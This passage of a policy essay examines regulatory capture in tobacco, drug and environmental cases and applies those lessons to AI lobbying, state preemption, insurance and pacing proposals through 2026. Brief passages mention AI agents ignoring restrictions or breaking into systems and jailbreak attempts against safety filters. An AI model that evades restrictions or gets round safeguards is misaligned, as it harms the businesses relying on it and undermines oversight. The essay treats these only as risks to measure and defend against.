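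Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases of capture, but they think false diagnoses are far more common. They also distinguish weak capture, in which the public is still better off with the rule than without it, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. Many of Stigler's followers went straight from finding capture to recommending deregulation, which makes sense only if the capture is strong.

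There is no agreed way to measure capture, even with an agreed definition. An article in ProMarket suggests that a widely accepted index might make officials think harder about industry influence, but notes a lack of qualified people to apply it without bias.

### A weak warning that blocked stronger ones

Pre-emption means a national law stops states from making their own, often stricter, rules. Cigarette companies obtained it in 1965. The previous year, the Federal Trade Commission had issued a rule requiring every pack and advertisement to state that smoking was dangerous and might cause death from cancer and other diseases. Several states were also considering their own warning requirements.

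Congress replaced all this with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act. It required packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", which mentioned neither cancer nor death. It also barred the states and the commission from requiring any other health warning on packs and, until mid-1969, any health warning in advertisements.

This case passes the test fairly easily. The Surgeon General had just linked smoking to lung cancer, so the public had a clear interest in a plain warning. A stronger rule already existed on paper, so the weak label moved policy away from that interest. The companies had hired Earle Clements, a former senator and ally of President Johnson, to lead their campaign in Congress. The label later helped them in court, where they could argue that smokers had been warned.

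The act may even count as strong capture. Its weak warning was better than none, but the alternative to the act was the commission's rule. The main doubt is whether that rule would have survived, since the companies would certainly have challenged the commission's authority to make it. Members of Congress from tobacco-growing states also needed little persuasion from the companies.

### Drug reviews with a deadline

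Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and in return the agency has promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. In 1997 Congress cut the standard period to 10 months and kept a six-month period for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Critics objected that the agency would depend on the companies it regulated. The fees now pay for about two-thirds of its work on human drugs.

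In 2008 Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether the deadlines affected safety. They found the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs, including Vioxx, in the last two months before a deadline. Those drugs were four to five times as likely as others to be withdrawn later or to need a serious safety warning, according to the medical newsletter item *News Briefs*. The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes, and its head of drugs, Janet Woodcock, said the agency did not approve a drug before it was ready (CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*).

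Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings, but said the FDA had missed many as well (KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). The corrections narrowed the gap without closing it. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the new figures: 15% of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline had serious safety problems, against 5% of the other 226. The original figures had been 14% and 3%. If the 88 drugs had done as well as the others, the number with problems would have been:

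0.05 × 88 ≈ 4, instead of 0.15 × 88 ≈ 13

The whole finding therefore rests on about nine drugs, some of which millions of people took.

This is much harder to call capture than the cigarette label. The industry wanted faster reviews and helped negotiate the deadlines, but patients with AIDS and cancer wanted faster reviews too. A company pays its fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the money doesn't directly reward approval. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access under the fee system had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to unsafe drugs. If those estimates are roughly right, the public gained on balance. The rush before deadlines would then be weak capture at worst, and Congress could address it by keeping the fees and giving reviewers more time on difficult cases.

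### The reviewer who joined the manufacturer

Curtis Wright was the FDA medical officer in charge of reviewing OxyContin, an opioid whose label suggested that its slow release would discourage abuse. He left the agency in 1997 and, after a short time at another company, joined Purdue Pharma, OxyContin's maker.

OxyContin's label said that the drug's delayed absorption was believed to reduce its potential for abuse, but Purdue had no clinical study showing that people would abuse it less than other opioids. The claim went against the public's interest in an accurate label, because Purdue's sales staff could use it to reassure doctors. It is harder to show why the FDA accepted the claim. Curtis Wright, who oversaw the FDA's review, later worked for Purdue, but this isn't enough to show the reason, since drug companies need former reviewers' skills and hire many of them. Better evidence is a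 2006 memorandum in which federal prosecutors wrote that Purdue employees had rented a room near Wright's office and spent several days helping him with his review.

Some evidence points against capture. Wright wrote in his review that OxyContin had shown no significant advantage over ordinary oxycodone except less frequent dosing, and he warned against competitive promotion. An official hoping only to please a future employer would probably have left that out. The case for capture is therefore suggestive but incomplete, and the rented room is stronger evidence for it than Wright's later job.

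The prospect of a job in industry can also make officials stricter, because they want to demonstrate their skill to future employers. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at a US financial regulator who later joined private law firms had, on average, obtained tougher results against companies while in government.

### More information than a regulator can read

American regulators must consider the significant comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if they don't. Wagner, whose work on strategic ignorance explained why companies avoid tests, argued in 2010 that this requirement rewards them for submitting more technical material during rule-making than officials or public interest groups can digest. She called the result information capture.

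In 2011 Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Before the agency published its drafts, industry contacted it about 170 times as often as public interest groups did. Industry then sent about four-fifths of the comments on the drafts, and public interest groups did not comment on roughly half of the rules.

The study shows how unequal the two sides were, but that inequality doesn't prove capture. A company that objects to a rule may be correcting a real mistake about how its equipment works. It may also send hundreds of pages only because it usually can't raise an objection in court later if it left it out. To prove capture, a critic would have to show that the EPA weakened a particular rule without a good reason, and trace the change to a submission that nobody else had time to check.

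### Influence on AI policy up to 2026

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, drew an early map of how the industry seeks influence. They interviewed 17 policy experts in January and February 2024, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Interviewees mentioned these channels most often:

| Channel | Interviews out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (deciding which problems people discuss) | 15 |
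| Direct advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through universities | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. There were few AI rules to capture at the time, so their answers are better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of what they achieve.

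The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry employed 85% of them, according to a count by the campaign group Public Citizen cited by Wei and colleagues. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, although this covered many subjects besides AI.

The companies and their investors also fund election campaigns, on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a group of political committees that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It opposes candidates who favour strict AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action,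 which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

Election results are poor evidence of capture. A political committee that supports candidates who were going to win anyway will have an impressive record without changing any votes. Its money may have more effect on politicians it never spends against, if they drop a bill after seeing what its spending did to a colleague. To detect this, researchers would need to compare what those politicians said about AI before and after the committee began spending.

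The dispute over state AI laws looks most like the cigarette case. In 2025 several large technology companies and investors supported a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The House passed one, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to one. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. New York has since opened registration for developers under the RAISE Act, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), so the state is still preparing to enforce the act.

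The industry has clearly acted, but it has not yet obtained the policy it wanted. It also has a reasonable argument, because complying with 50 different laws would be expensive and a single national law might protect people better. The wording of any federal law would show how much weight to give that argument. In 1965 Congress replaced stronger cigarette warnings with a weaker one. If Congress overrode the state AI laws but kept their incident reports, published frameworks and whistleblower protections, the comparison with 1965 would fail. If it put little in their place, the only evidence still needed to show capture would be evidence of what caused the change.

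In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of major AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares these patterns to the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The patterns are a useful guide to where to look for capture, but news reports mostly describe what companies tried to do, and other evidence is needed to show that a rule changed as a result.

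### What companies tell regulators about AI

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for information capture in AI policy. They collected 2,664 written comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence, their comments should have cited many sources.

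In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites. Many organisations of every kind cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 commenters in this part of the study accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Ten of the 38 were businesses and 13 were civil society groups.

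Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of information capture through public comments alone. This result is slightly less reassuring than it sounds, because the study compares comments at equal length, which removes some of the volume that worried Wagner. The study also can't show what officials did with the comments or what companies told them in private meetings. It does weaken companies' claim to favour policy based on evidence, since an industry that often calls for such policy could be expected to supply more evidence.

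### Asking for more evidence

Some critics of AI accuse the industry of using calls for evidence to block rules, as the tobacco companies did. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) print three statements that are hard to tell apart with their subjects blanked out, and invite readers to guess what each is about. The statements come from 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing California's AI safety bill, SB 1047.

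That is a good warning, but it can't show that anyone was insincere, because honest people use the same words. Casper and colleagues caution against treating everyone who makes the argument as one group.

The paper's better argument distinguishes substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, limit what a company may do. Process rules, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts, govern how it works. Not knowing whether an AI model is dangerous may justify waiting to ban it, but doesn't justify waiting to require its developer to register it, assess its risks and report accidents, because these rules produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 such measures.

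Opponents' two main objections are that paperwork is a burden and that reports will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply to the first that paperwork is far less of a burden than a ban, and that leading developers have already promised to do much of it. They reply to the second that reports would lead to stricter laws only by persuading lawmakers, and that a democracy should not be protected from information. This seems right in principle, although the line between the two kinds of rule is less clear in practice. A requirement to finish an independent risk assessment before release is a process rule, but it can delay a product for months.

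Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which asked for strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, including Meta, and the article did not disclose them. It later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying what they were. The article should have disclosed these ties, but a conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument, not necessarily to reject it, and the article left room for milder rules.

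Later events suggest that the two camps disagreed less than their quarrel implied. Five of the 17 authors went on to help write the California report, including two whose company ties Casper and colleagues had criticised. In it, Bommasani and colleagues recommended "evidence-generating policy", which is close to what Casper and colleagues wanted. Governor Newsom had asked for the report after vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, when he said that policy must rest on empirical evidence. The tobacco companies' demand for more research lasted over four decades, but this one led to a law a year after the veto, when Newsom signed SB 53, which includes incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

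The delay still had a drawback, since SB 53 is weaker than the bill it followed. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026) reports harsher criticism from Public Citizen, which attacked AI companies in August 2026 for warning the public of cyberattacks after they had blocked regulation.

### Rules that burden smaller rivals

The opposite accusation is that large developers want regulation because it will hurt their competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more generally that lawmakers who know they don't understand a technology turn for expertise to the dominant companies, which have their own interests.

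Stigler's point about limits on new competitors can apply even to useful rules. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how large drug companies can afford FDA approval more easily than small ones, and how American banking reforms in 2010 led many smaller banks to close. Suppose an AI law costs every developer $5 million a year. That is about 0.04% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, but 10% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 million.

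The laws that large developers have supported do not fit the accusation of regulatory capture well. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, whose strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's law uses the same threshold. A company trying to crush small rivals would be unlikely to support a law that exempts them from its strictest duties. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed also doubted that compliance costs would keep anyone out of a business in which training a model may cost a billion dollars.

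Licensing would fit the accusation better. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that he favoured a licensing agency for the most capable models. Two years later he told them that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have wanted protection from competitors in 2023 and decided he no longer needed it, or he may simply have changed his mind. The informal government review of new models since June 2026 could also favour large companies, whatever its purpose. When officials don't publish their standards, a developer with a big office in Washington is more likely to learn them.

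### Telling capture from persuasion

Regulators need to hear from companies, which often know most about the product. Some kinds of evidence can help to separate a company that is informing a regulator from one that is steering it:

| What to check | Suggests honest persuasion | Suggests capture |
|---|---|---|
| Public and private positions | The company says the same thing in both | It praises a rule in public and lobbies against it in private |
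| Standard of proof | It names in advance a result that would change its mind | It asks for more whenever results arrive |
| Who bears the cost | It supports rules that would cost it money | It supports only rules that cost its rivals more |
| Independent opinion | Experts with nothing to gain agree | Nearly all the supporters take the company's money |
| Changes to the draft | Officials can explain each change | The company's wording appears and nobody can say why |

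None of these signs proves capture, and some are ambiguous. A company may support a costly rule because it expects a worse one, and officials may adopt a trade association's clause because it is clearer than their own. The most useful evidence is usually a series of drafts of the rule and a record of who met whom between drafts. Governments could make such evidence easier to find by publishing records of officials' meetings with developers and the written material officials received.

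Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. That inconsistency would count against them, and would count for more if researchers could name the company, the bill and the change the company obtained. Until they can, the record on AI shows much effort to influence policy and a few weakened laws, but no case as complete as that of the cigarette label.

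### When the government puts pressure on the company

Carrigan and Coglianese note that economists have also studied the reverse, in which politicians can use the threat of regulation to extract benefits from companies. The clearest AI example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems.

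Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

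This is not capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because the industry did not steer the government, but their questions apply equally well when the government tries to steer industry. The public has an interest in military software that won't fail or change without warning, which a supplier able to alter its model could in theory threaten. The public also has an interest in companies being free to refuse work they think is dangerous. The two courts disagreed about the government's reasons, much as people disagree about a company's reasons in a capture case.

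The appeals court's reasoning could apply to every developer that runs its own models, not only Anthropic, because each can influence its models. If that ability is enough for a designation, the government could designate any of these developers, and one that depends on federal contracts would have to consider this before refusing a request or publishing an unwelcome finding.

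## What finally reduced the harm

Stigler's theory explains why a few companies with a lot at stake usually beat millions of consumers who each lose a little. The public can benefit from the same imbalance if a hazard starts to cost another powerful industry money, as leaded petrol eventually did. Knowledge of the hazard alone had achieved little. After Clair Patterson published his findings in 1965, American refiners kept increasing their use of lead until about 1970.

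### The device that lead destroyed

In 1970 Congress, worried mainly about smog, ordered carmakers to cut several exhaust pollutants by about 90% within roughly five years. Their best solution was the catalytic converter, which turns the pollutants into less harmful gases but stops working if the car burns leaded petrol. General Motors had introduced leaded petrol but sold its stake in the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*. In 1970 General Motors' president called for removing lead from petrol.

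*The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) describes the rules that followed. From the 1975 model year, new cars with converters had to use unleaded petrol, and their fuel inlets fitted only unleaded nozzles. Petrol stations had to stock the fuel. Demand for lead then fell as old cars were scrapped. Limits on refineries accounted for only about 36% of the fall in lead use between 1979 and 1988, but they made it happen sooner. By 1981 lead use had fallen to a level that new cars alone would not have achieved until about 1987.

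In August 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the limits on lead in petrol, and all sides expected it to weaken them. Loeb's *Leading the Charge* describes how the EPA instead strengthened them in October 1982, after many refiners had turned against the deregulation they had long wanted. New health evidence played a part, as did the refiners' self-interest. Several large refiners had already paid for equipment to make petrol with less lead, while small refineries were allowed looser limits. The large companies realised they would gain if the limits stayed in place and small refineries lost their exemptions.

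The EPA also let a refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed sell the difference to another refinery, and later let refineries save it for their own future use. Newell and Rogers think this saved the industry hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Putting a price on lead

In February 1985 the EPA decided to cut the limit from 1.10 grams per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.10 by the following January. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, estimated the effects for 1986:

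| Effect | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in middle-aged men | 5,897 |
| Less spending on car maintenance | 914 |
| Children's medical care and extra schooling avoided | 600 |
| Less of other exhaust pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| **Total benefit** | **7,821** |
| **Extra cost of refining** | **608** |

The EPA did not rely on the blood pressure studies because they were so new. Without them, the rule's benefits still came to about $1.9 billion, three times its cost. Lead corroded exhaust systems and spark plugs, so drivers saved more on maintenance than the rule cost refiners, even without counting any benefit to health.

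The figure for children came from simple multiplication. The rule would keep 172,000 children below the level of blood lead at which doctors recommended follow-up, and each would otherwise need about $900 of medical care and $2,600 of extra teaching:

172,000 × $3,500 ≈ $600 million

This estimate left out any lasting damage to children's intelligence, so it was almost certainly too low. But officials could compare it with the refiners' costs, which they could not do with a general warning about children's health. An EPA review of 15 cost-benefit analyses found that the one on lead had produced the largest gain.

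People could also see that the policy was working. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that Americans' average blood lead had fallen by 37% between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead in gasoline. Blood lead also rose and fell with the seasons, because people drove more in summer.

In April 1983 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, recommended that Britain move to unleaded petrol. It thought the evidence of harm from ordinary levels of lead was inconclusive, but the margin of safety was too small. The government agreed the same day, and from 1987 it taxed unleaded petrol less than leaded.

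Poorer countries took much longer to phase out leaded petrol, partly because officials were unsure about the alternatives and their cost, according to EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline*. Bribery also contributed to the delay. In 2010 Innospec, a manufacturer of the lead additive, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

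### The ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, who led the discovery of leaded petrol, also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. Robert Kehoe had made much the same promise about lead in 1925.

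The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when cheap alternatives already existed. DuPont looked for substitutes for other uses but cut back this work around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and the next year DuPont supported international limits. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988, soon after DuPont's chairman had told senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts, a scientific panel found that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within days the company promised to stop making CFCs.

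Historians disagree about why DuPont changed its mind. CFCs earned only about 2% of its revenue, and it could hope to charge more for substitutes that few rivals knew how to make. The new evidence was also much stronger. Whatever its reasons, DuPont had little reason to build factories for expensive substitutes while its competitors could go on selling cheap CFCs. The protocol removed that problem by limiting everyone, and it barred members from buying CFCs from countries that stayed out. Governments later turned the cuts into a complete phase-out, and the world has given up about 99% of the chemicals the treaty covers. Scientists expect most of the ozone layer to recover by about 2040.

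### Cigarettes and the limits of information

Cigarettes had no harmless substitute that smokers liked as much, and no large industry stood to gain from their disappearance. After the Surgeon General's report of 1964, American consumption per adult fell by about 3.5%, but more than half of that drop had reversed two years later. Information still persuaded many people to quit over the following decades, especially the better educated. The effects of other measures are easier to see.

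- **Taxes.** In rich countries, a 10% rise in price cuts consumption by about 4%, and young people respond more strongly. The settlement of 1998 worked like a tax, because the companies immediately raised their prices by 45 cents a pack.
- **Smoke-free workplaces.** Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz reviewed 26 studies in 2002. Such workplaces had 3.8 percentage points fewer smokers, and those who still smoked had about three fewer cigarettes a day.
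- **Advertising bans.** Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka compared 22 countries in 2000 and estimated that a comprehensive ban cut consumption by about 6%. Partial bans did little, because companies moved their advertising elsewhere.

The second estimate is less reliable and may be exaggerated, because employers whose staff already smoked less may have been more willing to ban smoking. New York City provides a check. Its smoking rate had barely changed for a decade, although residents had heard the same warnings as everyone else. In 2002 the city raised its tax from 8 cents to $1.50 a pack, and the next year it banned smoking in almost all workplaces. The share of adults who smoked fell from 21.6% to 19.2% in a single year.

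### When the replacement is also a hazard

After announcing in May 2000 that it would stop making PFOS, 3M kept the Scotchgard brand by switching to a related compound, PFBS. The amount of PFBS in a person's blood halves in about a month, compared with about five years for PFOS, so the switch was probably an improvement.

PFOA's replacement is more worrying. When 3M stopped supplying PFOA, DuPont began making its own. Under an agreement with the EPA, eight companies promised to phase it out by 2015, and DuPont replaced it with a process called GenX. Researchers then found GenX chemicals in the river that supplies drinking water to Wilmington, North Carolina. In 2021 the EPA set the safe daily dose of GenX below the one it had been using for PFOA. The agreement covered PFOA and closely related chemicals, so a company could comply and still sell something with similar risks.

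### What the successes had in common

| Hazard | Substitute | Industry that gained | Visible benefit | Rule for all competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol | Unleaded petrol, for less than 2 cents a gallon more | Carmakers, then large refiners | $7.8 billion against $0.6 billion | Limits on every refinery |
| CFCs | Less harmful refrigerants | Makers of the substitutes | Measured loss of ozone | Montreal Protocol |
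| Cigarettes | None that most smokers liked as much | None of comparable power | Deaths and treatment costs | Taxes and smoke-free laws |
| PFOS and PFOA | Related chemicals, some also hazardous | Makers of the replacements | Falling blood levels | Late and incomplete |

Four cases can't prove that these conditions are necessary, and smoking fell substantially with only some of them. But the two hazards that met all four conditions fell quickly once they did, after years in which evidence alone had changed the companies' behavior very little.

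### Who loses money when an AI model fails

For some hazards, businesses that use frontier AI could do what the carmakers did. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts loses money if the agent ignores a restriction, so it has reason to pay for a more obedient model, which also benefits everyone else. But the bank has no similar reason to pay for safeguards against the model helping a stranger plan a biological attack, because it loses nothing if that happens.

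Insurers could push many customers at once to improve safety, but many are withdrawing cover instead. In January 2026 the organisation that writes standard American policy wording introduced exclusions for generative AI at insurers' request, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The broadest, which insurers may choose whether to use, removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as libel. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most policies still did not mention AI in September, which left insurers and customers to argue over each claim. By November the exclusions were spreading (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*), although EconoFact notes that some insurers are selling new cover designed for AI.

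Insurers' main fear is that many customers will lose money at the same moment. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims and will almost never see more than 25. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, there is a one-in-1,000 chance of this bill:

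10,000 × $1 million = $10 billion

The average loss is $10 million in both cases, but only the second could bankrupt the insurer. Developers face the same shortage of cover. Semafor reported that OpenAI had obtained at most $300 million in cover for new AI risks, and even that figure was in dispute. Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

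An insurance exclusion leaves the loss with the customer, who may then demand a safer model or a promise that the developer will pay. Anthropic has made some such promises with no upper limit (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). But an insurer that excludes all generative AI treats careful and careless developers the same. Lower premiums for models that do well in independent tests would reward care, but they may take a long time to arrive, since insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature (Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*).

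AI also lacks a figure like the EPA's, because nobody can reliably estimate the cost of a catastrophe that has not happened. But developers could count how many times per million tasks their agents break into systems or get around restrictions. If they all counted the same way, the public could see whether a rule was working, as it could with blood lead levels.

### Removing the dangerous part

Refiners added lead to petrol, so they could leave it out. Newell and Rogers contrast this with sulphur, which occurs naturally in coal. Some AI hazards are like lead in that developers can avoid them and lose little that customers value. For example, a developer can stop a chatbot from flirting with children, or test a model without internet access.

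Others are more like the sulphur, and removing them takes work. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested filters that screen conversations for help with dangerous weapons. The filters cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by only about 0.4 percentage points, but required nearly a quarter more computing power. The same year, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data of small models. Extensive retraining by a simulated attacker did not restore the missing knowledge, and the models' other abilities did not suffer. But a more capable model might infer the missing information, or an attacker could supply it.

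Developers may be unable to separate hacking ability from the product, because a model that can find and repair a software flaw can usually exploit it. They can still restrict who uses that ability.

When the dangerous part of a product can be removed, removing it is a better model for policy than banning sales of the product. People kept their cars when lead was taken out of gasoline and their refrigerators when CFCs were replaced, so few had reason to fight the change. In 1985, the EPA postponed a complete ban on lead in gasoline because some older engines might have needed a small amount. More than a billion people use AI, many of them for work or medical questions, and a ban would remove those benefits along with the hazards. It would also unite nearly every customer and developer against the regulator.

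A supposedly safer design still needs independent testing. Cigarette companies sold "light" brands that produced less tar in machine tests, but smokers inhaled more deeply and got little or no benefit.

Some critics think the dangerous part of AI is its capability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build and test their models, and he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that nobody is close to knowing how to ensure that AI far more capable than people is safe. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If he is right, there is not yet an AI equivalent of unleaded petrol, and the petrol example supports limits on the most capable models rather than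 on AI in general.

### Rules that rivals share

Anthropic has shown how much further a developer might go if its competitors had to do the same. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, but wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic gives something up by taking these steps, so they are better evidence than a statement of principle. It may also expect a law to hold back its rivals, as the large refiners did, but that would not make the law a bad one.

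Amodei also proposes independent audits and outside evaluators with access like that of employees, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These evaluators could check whether each developer was really waiting. Meta's settlement, whose limits tighten if TikTok and YouTube join, addresses competition through a private agreement, but an American law or settlement can't bind a developer in China. The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out by closing members' markets to their CFCs. An AI treaty would need a comparable penalty, perhaps the loss of access to advanced chips, and it would work only if the countries that make the chips joined and no country outside the treaty could make its own.

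## How far the comparison with frontier AI holds

Leaded petrol, CFCs and cigarettes are famous because the warnings about them proved right. Few people write histories of products that alarmed scientists and then turned out to be harmless. Lessons for AI drawn from well-known disasters therefore come from a biased sample.

Suppose 100 new products each attract a credible warning. Twenty turn out to be seriously harmful and 80 do not. The makers deny the danger of 18 of the harmful products and 72 of the harmless ones. A historian who studies only the 20 disasters will find that the maker denied the danger in 90% of them, and may conclude that denial is a sign of guilt. But the share of harmful products among all those whose makers denied the danger is:

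18 ÷ (18 + 72) = 20%

This is the same as the share among all 100 products, so a denial reveals nothing.

The disasters are still good evidence of how companies hid real hazards and why governments were slow to act, but poor evidence of how often a new warning is right. Lawsuits add to the bias, because much of what historians know about DuPont and the cigarette companies comes from court cases, and people rarely sue a company that found a hazard early and fixed it.

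### Counting the false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published case studies of early warnings that governments had ignored. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, in which a government acted on a warning that proved wrong, but received none they thought suitable. For a second volume, Hansen and Tickner (2013) looked for such cases in writing *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, and found 88 that critics had described as over-regulation.

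Hansen and Tickner set two conditions for a false alarm. A government must have taken measures against a suspected risk, such as a ban or a warning label. Later evidence must then have shown, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk did not exist. They sorted the 88 cases as follows:

| Finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
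| No government had regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The critics' list of false alarms even included damage to the ozone layer. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with hazards that governments missed.

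Their count doesn't support such a broad claim. The cases came from critics' complaints, so four in 88 is the share of those complaints that held up. The share of all regulations that were mistaken could be higher or lower. The share of false alarms also depends heavily on the unsettled cases. Among only the real risks and confirmed false alarms, it is 4 ÷ 32, or about 13%. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be needless regulation, it would be 36 ÷ 64, or about 56%.

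The definition also makes a false alarm hard to prove. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Hansen and Tickner also excluded alarms that did harm but didn't lead to regulation. For example, the claim that the MMR vaccine caused autism led fewer British parents to have their children vaccinated, although health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

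Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their publisher, the European Environment Agency, also has a position in the debate. *More or less precaution?*, the agency's chapter in the same volume, blames vested interests for much of the opposition to precaution. Hansen and Tickner's review supports the claim that critics exaggerate over-regulation more strongly than it supports the claim that over-regulation is rare.

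The swine flu scare is the false alarm most like the worst fears about AI, because officials thought they had to act before the disaster or not at all. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after reports of a rare nerve disease among the roughly 40 million people who had received the vaccine.

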